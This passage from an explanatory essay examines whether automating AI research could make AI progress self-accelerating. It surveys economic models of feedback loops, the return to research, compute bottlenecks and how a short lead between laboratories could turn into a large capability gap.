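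Feedback of this kind has produced long accelerations before. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers and more people thinking of better ways to farm. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, and Davidson and colleagues expect any such acceleration to be one part of an S-shaped curve.

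### From research to capability and back

Cunningham and colleagues model a feedback loop with three steps. First, research raises algorithmic efficiency, which means a laboratory needs less computation to train a model to a given level of capability. By one measure, the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. Second, higher efficiency raises capability, because the laboratory can train a better model on the same chips. Third, higher capability raises research effort, because better AI systems do more of the work.

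The strength of each step is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input when the other inputs stay the same. The elasticities of successive steps multiply. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.3%, then 1% more efficiency raises the pace of discovery by 0.6% through better AI systems.

Efficiency also affects discovery directly, with no AI involved, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. The economist Charles Jones built a 1995 model of innovation around this effect. The two routes add up:

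total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery)

"Discovery" here means the amount of efficiency that research adds each month. Efficiency keeps growing by the same percentage only if discovery rises by 1% whenever efficiency does, so progress accelerates by itself only if the total elasticity is above one. If the direct effect is 0.5, the 0.6 from better AI systems brings the total to 1.1, just above that threshold.

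| Total elasticity | Growth rate after efficiency has risen tenfold | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63% of the starting rate | Progress fades |
| 1.0 | The same as at the start | Progress is steady |
| 1.1 | 126% of the starting rate | Progress accelerates |

The table assumes that staff and chips stay fixed. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found direct effects well below one, which is why steady progress has needed more and more researchers. Staff and compute in AI research have also grown rapidly, so the field's fast progress so far doesn't show that the total is above one.

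### Is the loop strong enough now?

The direct effect is hard to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three quantities that a laboratory could in principle estimate:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have staff numbers and computing power at the leading laboratories, so the return is about one.

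The measure of capability here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. The score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of training compute. If better algorithms help as much as extra compute does, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, and tripling efficiency adds about seven.

There is almost no direct evidence about the remaining quantity, the effect of capability on research effort, but we can calculate how large it must be to meet the condition. If the return is one, each ECI point must add about 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%, to research effort. A 1% gain in efficiency then adds 0.065 of a point, which adds 1% to research effort and so produces another 1% gain in efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from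 Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison with reality using the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

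At 9% a point, a 1% gain in efficiency produces a further gain of 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for an eventual total of about 2.3%. A loop too weak to sustain itself can therefore still more than double what a laboratory gets from its outside inputs. The loop is like Yudkowsky's reactor before it becomes self-sustaining, but its multiplication factor of 0.56 is far below the threshold of one.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, because the staff assessed themselves and their work is only part of research. If staff work is half of the process, the overall speed-up is 1.6 times. Over 16 points, that is about 3% per point, a fifth of what the condition requires.

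The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold, across the whole process of building a model, including the training after the main run. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% or 8% a point. The fourfold figure would then meet the threshold, though a more believable 3% a point would not. But laboratories have recently given much more inference compute to coding agents, and counting that as research effort would lower the return and raise the threshold. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet sustaining itself seems likely to be right, mainly because the fourfold figure is so generous.

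An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose AI made research 1.2 times as productive over the first ten points and four times as productive by the sixteenth. The gain would be less than 2% a point over the first ten and 22% a point over the last six, well above the threshold, though the average would be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

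### Bursts that end

Even if the total elasticity rises above one, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of building a model much more than others, which would cause "growth spurts". Suppose a training process has two parts that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second part ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5. Overall efficiency can never more than double. A 1% improvement to the second part raises overall efficiency by about 0.5% at the start, but by only 0.09% after a tenfold improvement. The feedback loop weakens by the same proportion unless AI learns to improve the first part too.

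A burst can also end because a component reaches a natural limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its full speed, research can at most double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results take few resources to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and smaller gains where checking takes more, such as designing a new kind of model.

Some evidence suggests that gains run out quickly. In an experiment that METR published in July 2026, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that contributors compete to train as fast as possible. People's improvements cost roughly $2,500 per 1% of extra speed, according to interviews with contributors. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from one run on one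 problem, so other kinds of research may give different results.

Payoff thresholds could also cause bursts, because capability has an unusually large effect on research effort while a laboratory crosses one. Suppose research effort doubles over three ECI points and elsewhere rises by 5% a point. During the crossing, each point adds about 26%, which is above the 15% needed for research to keep speeding itself up. Gaining three points requires about a 60% increase in efficiency, which takes five months if efficiency triples each year, and less time as research speeds up. Then the effect drops back to 5% a point. The laboratory still does research at twice its old speed, but further gains in capability are too small a boost to research to keep it accelerating.

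The burst might also be confined to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. An AI system could keep getting better at optimising training code while making little progress on work whose results are hard to check. They consider narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than general acceleration. It could still give a laboratory a large lead on benchmarks, but that would be a much smaller advantage than a general lead. But they allow that a narrow system might discover something with wide uses, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

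### A reproduction number for research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at nearly the same condition in a form that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. In Burtsev's model, AI progress amplifies itself if each improvement brings about more than enough further research to replace it:

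reproduction number = (possible gain × share passed on) ÷ growing difficulty

The possible gain is how much an improvement in AI systems could raise research productivity if laboratories wasted none of it. The share passed on is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next model after checking, testing and training. Growing difficulty is how much the same improvement lowers productivity by using up easy ideas. For example, if an improvement could raise productivity by 10%, but slow review wastes half of that gain and the next improvement is 4% harder to find, the reproduction number is 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25. If slower review let only 30% of the gain through, it would be 0.75.

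A shortage of reviewers, like the one at Anthropic, lowers the share passed on. Better review could therefore turn a fading process into a self-amplifying one even if the underlying models don't improve. Burtsev notes that people can stay involved without lowering the share much, as long as they can evaluate AI's work efficiently.

Doubling the number of researchers does not change the reproduction number in his basic model, because the gains and the growing difficulty both arrive sooner. A rich laboratory with a reproduction number below one can therefore improve its models much faster than a poorer laboratory with a number above one.

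Crossing one may be invisible at first. If the number is only slightly above one, each cycle adds only slightly more than the last. However fast the research is, the effect of an improvement takes at least this long to double:

cycle length × ln(2) ÷ ln(reproduction number)

With a six-month cycle and a reproduction number of 1.1, the effect of automated research doubles every 3.6 years. If the growing difficulty of research would otherwise halve its productivity every year, the doubling time is about 14 years. Meanwhile, the laboratory's chips and staff may be tripling every year, so nobody could pick out the extra growth from its benchmark scores. With a reproduction number of 2, the effect could double every six months, which would be hard to miss.

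Burtsev therefore recommends estimating the gains and the difficulty over successive generations of models. A project that did this well might know, years before its rivals could tell, that it had crossed the threshold, although at 1.1 it would not yet have gained much from crossing it.

In his scenarios, the reproduction number rises and then falls. He assumes that current methods have a limit and that improvements get much harder to find near it. In a scenario with fairly weak feedback, the reproduction number peaks at about 1.06 and drops below one well before AGI, but AGI still arrives after 13 years instead of 24 without feedback. In his strongest scenario, AGI takes four and a half years and superintelligence follows less than six months later, compared with 72 years without feedback.

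These dates are illustrative. Burtsev set the 24 years to match expert surveys. Nobody has directly measured the strength of the feedback, so he chose values that produce different kinds of behaviour. The order of events is more useful than the dates. Feedback can bring AGI much closer even if it amplifies itself only briefly, and a new research method that raises the limit can start another period of self-amplification. He also extends the model to several projects that learn from one another.

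### What would happen after full automation?

Most of the work published by Forethought starts from a later stage, when AI already does all the research. If AI systems are the whole research workforce, doubling the quality of their software has the same effect as doubling the workforce. Progress then accelerates if the return to research, which these papers call r, is above one. This return is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

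Software could still improve quickly for a year if r were 0.7. Forethought considers a case in which the first doubling takes a month. At that r, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year even though progress was slowing. With an r of 3, the second doubling would take 19 days, the third 12, and the fifth less than five.

Epoch AI estimated r from the past growth of research staff and algorithmic efficiency. Its estimates were about 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought estimates that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software, but lowers this range to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips.

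Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set out how they move from the evidence to a single best guess:

- They start from the 1.4 for image recognition.
- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes models more capable.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run.
- They lower it to 3, and then to 1.7, because chips would no longer be growing in number as they did in the past.
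- They lower it to 1.2, because researchers will have used up many of the easier ideas by 2030.

Each step in the estimate is a judgement, and the result is close to one, the threshold between accelerating and fading progress. They therefore use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

They assume that full automation replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour. But they expect software progress to be only about eight times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and their experiments still need chips. They also guess that software would reach its limits after gains equal to 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress, but they call this distance a massive uncertainty.

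Running the model many times with different values gives about a 60% chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. A year's worth of progress means what better software and more compute have together achieved per year recently. The model holds compute fixed, so all of the progress has to come from software.

With every input at its middle value, the model has software doubling every three months before automation and about every 11 days just after it. As improvements feed back into research, the doubling time falls to about 10 days and then starts rising, because r drops below one after about eight doublings. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, equal to a little over three years of recent AI progress. If the AI workforce had stayed at 900 times the original labour, growing difficulty would have allowed only about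 11 doublings, or 1.4 years of progress. Compounding therefore more than doubles the year's progress, but mostly by preventing a slowdown, since nearly all the increase in speed comes from the initial jump.

Davidson and Houlden say the simulation probably exaggerates the speed-up, because cruder AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. This is Christiano's argument about slightly worse systems, applied to ideas instead of profits. But their broad conclusion stays the same when they let the speed-up build gradually over five years. Training each new model also takes time, and the results are similar in a version where laboratories use some of their gains to shorten training runs. Davidson and Houlden also cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

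### Loops through chips and money

AI could improve chip design and chip production as well as software. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%. They give about 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips and about 80% for one in which AI and robots build more of them. The chance is about 75% for software and chip design together, and about 90% for all three. These figures don't account for any human decision to slow down, and Davidson and colleagues describe the paper as a rough research note.

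Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone can sustain it in combination. A working paper of April 2026 by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek gives the general rule, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it. The paper sets out a matrix, or grid of numbers, showing how strongly each input that accumulates, such as algorithmic efficiency, data or compute, speeds up its own growth and that of the others. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix of elasticities measures the combined strength of all the loops, and progress accelerates if it is above one. For example, if two loops each feed back on themselves with a strength of 0.7 and on each other with a strength of 0.4, their combined strength is 1.1.

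The inputs can include money, since better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. In the calculation based on the fourfold figure, the software loop has a strength of 0.56, so loops through revenue would have to supply another 0.44 to reach 1. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that such loops already operate within AI companies, but the elasticities needed to measure them are mostly unknown.

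These loops are also slower, because designing a chip or building a factory takes years, while a laboratory can test a new algorithm in days. A project with a three-month lead would have to extend it mainly through the software loop.

### Forecasts of faster research

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert's estimate was 20%, and the median superforecaster's was 8%. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, as Davidson and Houlden assume, tripling the pace would fit three years' growth, a thousandfold increase, into one year.

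Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of much the same outcome, assuming AI has already automated all of AI research. This can be consistent with the lower forecasts. Someone who accepted the 60% and saw no other route to such growth could reach the experts' 20% by giving full automation a one-in-three chance of happening in time, or the superforecasters' 8% by giving it about a one-in-eight chance.

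Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more confident about automation. In May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast came after the rapid spread of coding agents that year, which METR's participants had not seen. But even if a system could build its successor, each generation could still be harder to improve than the last, as in the toy model where each doubling needs three times as many papers.

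## Does the need for computing power limit the effect?

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments at a time, each lasting a week, and employs 1,000 researchers, so each can run an experiment about every ten weeks. If the laboratory crossed a threshold and replaced them with a million AI researchers of equal skill, each would wait about 190 years for a turn, and the laboratory would still complete only 100 experiments a week.

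A million AI researchers could choose experiments better than a thousand could. If a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and one in four yields an improvement instead of one in 20, it makes 25 improvements a week instead of five. Perfect choices would raise that to 100, so a thousandfold increase in research labour would raise output 20-fold at most, unless the researchers also found ways to run more experiments on the same chips. The AI researchers also need chips to run on, and the laboratory may have to take those from its experiments.

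The value of crossing a threshold depends on how well research labour can replace compute, which nobody has settled. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a recent model of self-improving AI, leaves out experimental compute, so it cannot show when a shortage of it would stop progress from accelerating.

### What laboratories' spending suggests

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Here it is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory raises its compute per researcher when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. If pay rises tenfold relative to that price, a laboratory with an elasticity of one uses ten times as much compute per researcher, while one with an elasticity of zero uses the same amount as before. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below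 one. When they are complements, a shortage of either limits research output. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database and chip prices from rental rates. For pay, they used company accounts where they could and job advertisements or salary websites elsewhere. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024.

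The model has two versions. One uses staff and raw compute as its inputs. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and laboratories shifted their spending towards it, as they would if the two were substitutes. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58.

The other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. These experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of compute halves while the largest run grows tenfold, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. Laboratories still devoted a growing share of their spending to such experiments, as they would if researchers could not do without them. The estimate in this version is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve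 nothing without extra experiments.

Whether acceleration can sustain itself depends heavily on the choice of version. If the elasticity is above one, an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips needs only a return to research above one, as in the previous section. If the elasticity is below one, the fixed stock of chips limits research effort, and progress could keep accelerating only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a fixed team of people could have started the process without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

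Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The raw-compute version has better data behind it, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and doing so lowered it to about zero. The frontier-experiment version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of frontier-sized experiments never varies in their data. They concede that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. They also describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran, but when they calculate compute prices differently, the raw-compute estimate falls from above one to 0.89. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

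### Most research compute goes on experiments

In Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, generating training data, models that OpenAI never released and other research.

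Two smaller Chinese companies disclosed comparable spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, with wide margins of error. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

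OpenAI therefore spent about nine dollars on other research compute for every dollar on final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one unit of research compute for every three of training. The two ratios use different categories, since many experiments are training runs. A drift in the ratio over the decade would affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates, but a constant error in it would not.

Heavy spending on experiments shows that laboratories find them valuable, but it doesn't show that they are irreplaceable. It does allow a rough calculation. If a company minimises its costs, an input's share of its budget equals the percentage by which output rises when the company has 1% more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that share and an elasticity of substitution of one, doubling research labour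 on the same chips would raise output by 26%, and a hundredfold increase would raise it less than fivefold. In the invented case, crossing the threshold would have been worth far less if North's research labour alone had doubled when it reached 100.

The feedback would also weaken. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is exactly one, labour's share multiplied by the return to research must exceed one, so a share of a third requires a return above three. Forethought put the return between one and four before allowing for a fixed supply of chips, and only the part of that range above three would be enough.

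### Some discoveries pay off only at large scale

A shortage of compute could also limit what a laboratory gains from its discoveries. An earlier study estimated that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed or replaced one improvement at a time in a small modern language model and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same performance.

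Most of the improvements individually saved less than half of the computation. Together, they made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard kind of network before the transformer, which is the design behind current language models. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so some of the savings overlapped. Even with generous allowances for innovations that Gundlach and colleagues could not test, the total gain for small models was less than a hundredfold.

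They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to 2023 computing budgets gives a gain of about 350-fold from the switch to transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, called Chinchilla scaling, multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two innovations whose gains depend on size, transformers and Chinchilla scaling, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

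This is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth of GPT-3's 175 billion, and a small error in the trend would change the result considerably. The study also stops at 2023, before models that reason at length, and it did not test the effect of better training data. But its main finding, that an algorithm's benefit depends on how much compute its user has, doesn't rely on the exact figure of 3,360.

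Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have come from buying chips. Gundlach and colleagues show how this can happen with a single design, a recent type of transformer. As compute grows, its measured efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. So the calculation in the previous section, in which efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, may overstate what research effort would achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

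Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case to show how completely compute could limit an automated laboratory. The usual assumption is that capability equals algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. They suppose instead that

capability = (the smaller of efficiency and training compute) × training compute

| Efficiency | Training compute | Capability, usual assumption | Capability, extreme case |
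|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With compute fixed at 100, a tenfold improvement in algorithms does not raise the laboratory's capability. The laboratory benefits from the better methods only as it acquires more chips. Doubling its compute then quadruples its capability.

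Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that this would happen. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to keep scaling. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have little reason to look for methods it couldn't run, and could direct its AI researchers towards methods that make better use of small training runs. University researchers already do this to some extent. No one knows how much is left for a million AI researchers to find there. The small gains at small scale so far are only weak evidence that little remains, because the best-funded laboratories had other priorities.

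### Getting more from the same chips

The most detailed case that compute need not stop an acceleration is Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson. He starts with the economists' objection that studies of other industries usually find labour and equipment to be complements. One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.7 in American manufacturing. If the same held for AI research, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast without more compute.

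The table applies his formula, which gives labour and compute equal weight, to different elasticities. It shows how many times faster research would go on the same chips.

| Elasticity of substitution | 1,000 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
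| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

Davidson thinks the true value for AI research probably lies between 0.83 and 1. He points out that the industrial estimates come from settings in which the ratio of workers to equipment varied by a factor of about two, so they are weak evidence about a thousandfold change. They also mostly cover short periods. Over longer ones, companies reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, and very fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days. The estimates also account for extra workers but not cleverer ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

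His most concrete argument is that compute matters only because researchers need it to run experiments. In the example at the start, each experiment takes a hundredth of the chips for a week, so the laboratory can run 100 a week. If a run one-tenth the size were equally informative, it could run 1,000. Stopping unpromising runs early might double that to 2,000, and more efficient code might double it again to 4,000, which would be 40 times the original number with the same chips.

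AI has already made training code more efficient, but by much less than this example assumes. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose changes cut the training time of language models by 1%. A saving that small would add one experiment a week to the original hundred.

One objection is that small experiments may not be good enough. If a laboratory needs experiments that are, say, 1% of the size of its largest training run, better algorithms don't help, because they make the experiments and the largest run more efficient by the same proportion. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than before. He argues that progress in algorithms would have slowed if those experiments were essential.

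Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken that reply. Much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from growth in the size of training runs, which could have hidden a slowdown in discovery. An automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would not benefit from that growth.

On the other hand, the same study supports Davidson's view that researchers can extrapolate from small runs. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage from the trend across several model sizes, all thousands of times smaller than the largest models. But they already knew which designs to compare, and a laboratory searching through thousands of new ideas would have to fit such a trend for each. They also warn that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. A laboratory that relied on small tests could therefore reject an algorithm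 that would have put it ahead.

Davidson's last argument is that a laboratory needs only one productive route to progress. It might improve its training data, or the software that lets an agent use tools, without many large experiments. If compute holds back one kind of research, the AI researchers can move to another.

He concludes that compute probably wouldn't hold back the early stages of an acceleration but could well do so later. The table only partly supports this. With a thousand times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast at the bottom of his preferred range and 32 times as fast at the top, a large difference when estimating how far ahead a laboratory could get. His range also depends on his judgement that a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible, which he bases on conversations with researchers and his own thinking about what abundant AI labour could do.

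He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year. At the usual pace of tenfold a year, that much progress would take five years. A range this wide is reasonable because so little is known.

### An experiment that could help settle it

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed in 2025 that researchers run experiments instead of relying on historical data. An experimenter would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each team achieved. Separate tests would check how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

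Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to vary labour and compute at random, but acknowledge that this is expensive. AI agents could stand in for the human teams at lower cost. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

Suppose labour and compute matter equally, and doubling both doubles output. Doubling only the staff would raise output by 33% if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, by 41% if it were one, and by 50% if the two were perfect substitutes. Few managers could guess accurately enough to tell these results apart. A tenfold increase in staff would separate them much better, because output would rise 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold or 5.5-fold, respectively. Agents would make such an increase practical, since an experimenter can run ten times as many of them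 without hiring anybody.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed this as an experiment they wanted to see. The nearest published test is METR's NanoGPT study, but METR counted the agents' running costs and the chips for their experiments together, so the results cannot show whether the agents stalled because they ran out of good ideas or needed more compute.

### Who gains if chips are scarce

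If labour is a poor substitute for compute, crossing a payoff threshold first may matter less than owning more chips. Suppose South has three times as much compute as North, but North crosses a threshold three months earlier, which multiplies its research labour by ten. South gets the same tenfold increase when it crosses. Labour and compute have equal weight, and research speed is measured relative to North's pace before it crossed.

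| Elasticity of substitution | North after crossing | South before crossing | South after crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, North gains only about one month's worth of research on South during its three months alone, and South then makes that up in less than two weeks. If labour and compute are perfect substitutes, North gains more than ten months' worth, and South needs over ten months to recover it. The threshold and the interval between the two crossings are the same in both cases.

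Algorithms that work best at large scale would favour South further. In Cunningham and colleagues' extreme case, a laboratory with an efficiency of 1,000 and compute of 100 has a capability of 10,000, while a rival with an efficiency of 200 and compute of 300 has a capability of 60,000.

The largest developers have far more compute than the smaller ones. OpenAI's 2024 research compute budget of $5 billion was about 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's over roughly the same period. The gap may be wider now, since OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The 2026 figure includes compute for serving customers, so it is not comparable with the 2024 research budget. Anthropic has also secured more compute, and SpaceX now rents some of its rapidly growing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

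A shortage of computing power can make a smaller laboratory inventive. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, whose researchers developed several methods that save compute. A laboratory with much larger training runs loses more when a risky idea fails, so it may prefer proven methods. But testing whether a new method works at scale takes chips, and the larger laboratory has more of them.

A laboratory that crosses a threshold first but has too few chips could try to buy more with the revenue from its better model. Suppose it spends $25 billion a year on compute, half of it for research, and the new model brings in another $10 billion. The laboratory spends $6 billion of this new revenue on compute, but $4 billion of that goes to serving the new customers. The remaining $2 billion raises its research compute by 16%. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research output, as in the earlier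 calculation, research speeds up by about 10%, which is useful but much less than the gain from crossing a threshold that doubles output.

The laboratory may not have to wait for the revenue, because investors might pay for a large expansion as soon as they believed it had automated its research. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors still provide most of the money AI companies spend, although the companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and Anthropic's has grown faster. To convince investors, the laboratory would have to reveal some of what it had achieved. If it kept its best system for internal use, it would earn nothing from customers in the meantime.

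Building computing capacity also takes time, even for a laboratory with enough money. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, by a count that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Renting existing capacity is quicker. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a rich enough laboratory could outbid other users for some of it. But world AI computing capacity grows only about 3.3-fold a year. To get ten times as much compute within a year, a laboratory would have to triple its share of the world's supply while its rivals were bidding for the same chips.

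## How would a short lead become a large gap?

Suppose two projects have the same chips and methods and equally good researchers, but one started six months earlier. If neither learns anything from the other, the later project will reach every level of capability six months after the leader. The gap in capability between them will still grow if progress is speeding up, shrink if it is slowing down, and stay the same if it is steady.

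### The same lead with different gaps

Let x stand for capability, with both projects starting at 1, and suppose that

growth in x per year = k × x^(1 + r)

Here k is 1.1. If r is zero, capability roughly triples every year, much as algorithmic efficiency has done recently. The exponent, 1 + r, corresponds to the total elasticity in the earlier account of self-sustaining acceleration, so progress speeds up by itself if r is above zero and fades if it is below. (Forethought uses the same letter for the return to research, which is a different quantity.)

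After t years, the leader's capability is e^(kt) if r is zero, and otherwise

x = (1 − r × k × t)^(−1/r)

The rival is where the leader was six months ago, so its capability comes from the same formulas with t − 0.5 in place of t. The gap, measured as the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's, is therefore the factor by which the leader's capability has grown in the past six months.

| Time since the leader started | Fading progress (r = −0.5) | Steady progress (r = 0) | Accelerating progress (r = 0.5) |
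|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 1 year 6 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| 1 year 9 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 69 |

By the last row, the rival in the right-hand column has become ten times as capable in 15 months. But the leader has reached 711, and most of that gain came in the previous few weeks.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect any gap to grow ever faster once AI automates its own research. They conclude that whoever crosses that threshold first could turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. The right-hand column supports their expectation about the gap but not their conclusion, because the rival is still only six months from the leader's current position.

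Nobody knows whether the right-hand column will apply. Progress accelerates by itself in 49% of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if the return to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared. Once that pace had held for six months, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at today's speed.

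### Ceilings, and what changes the lead time

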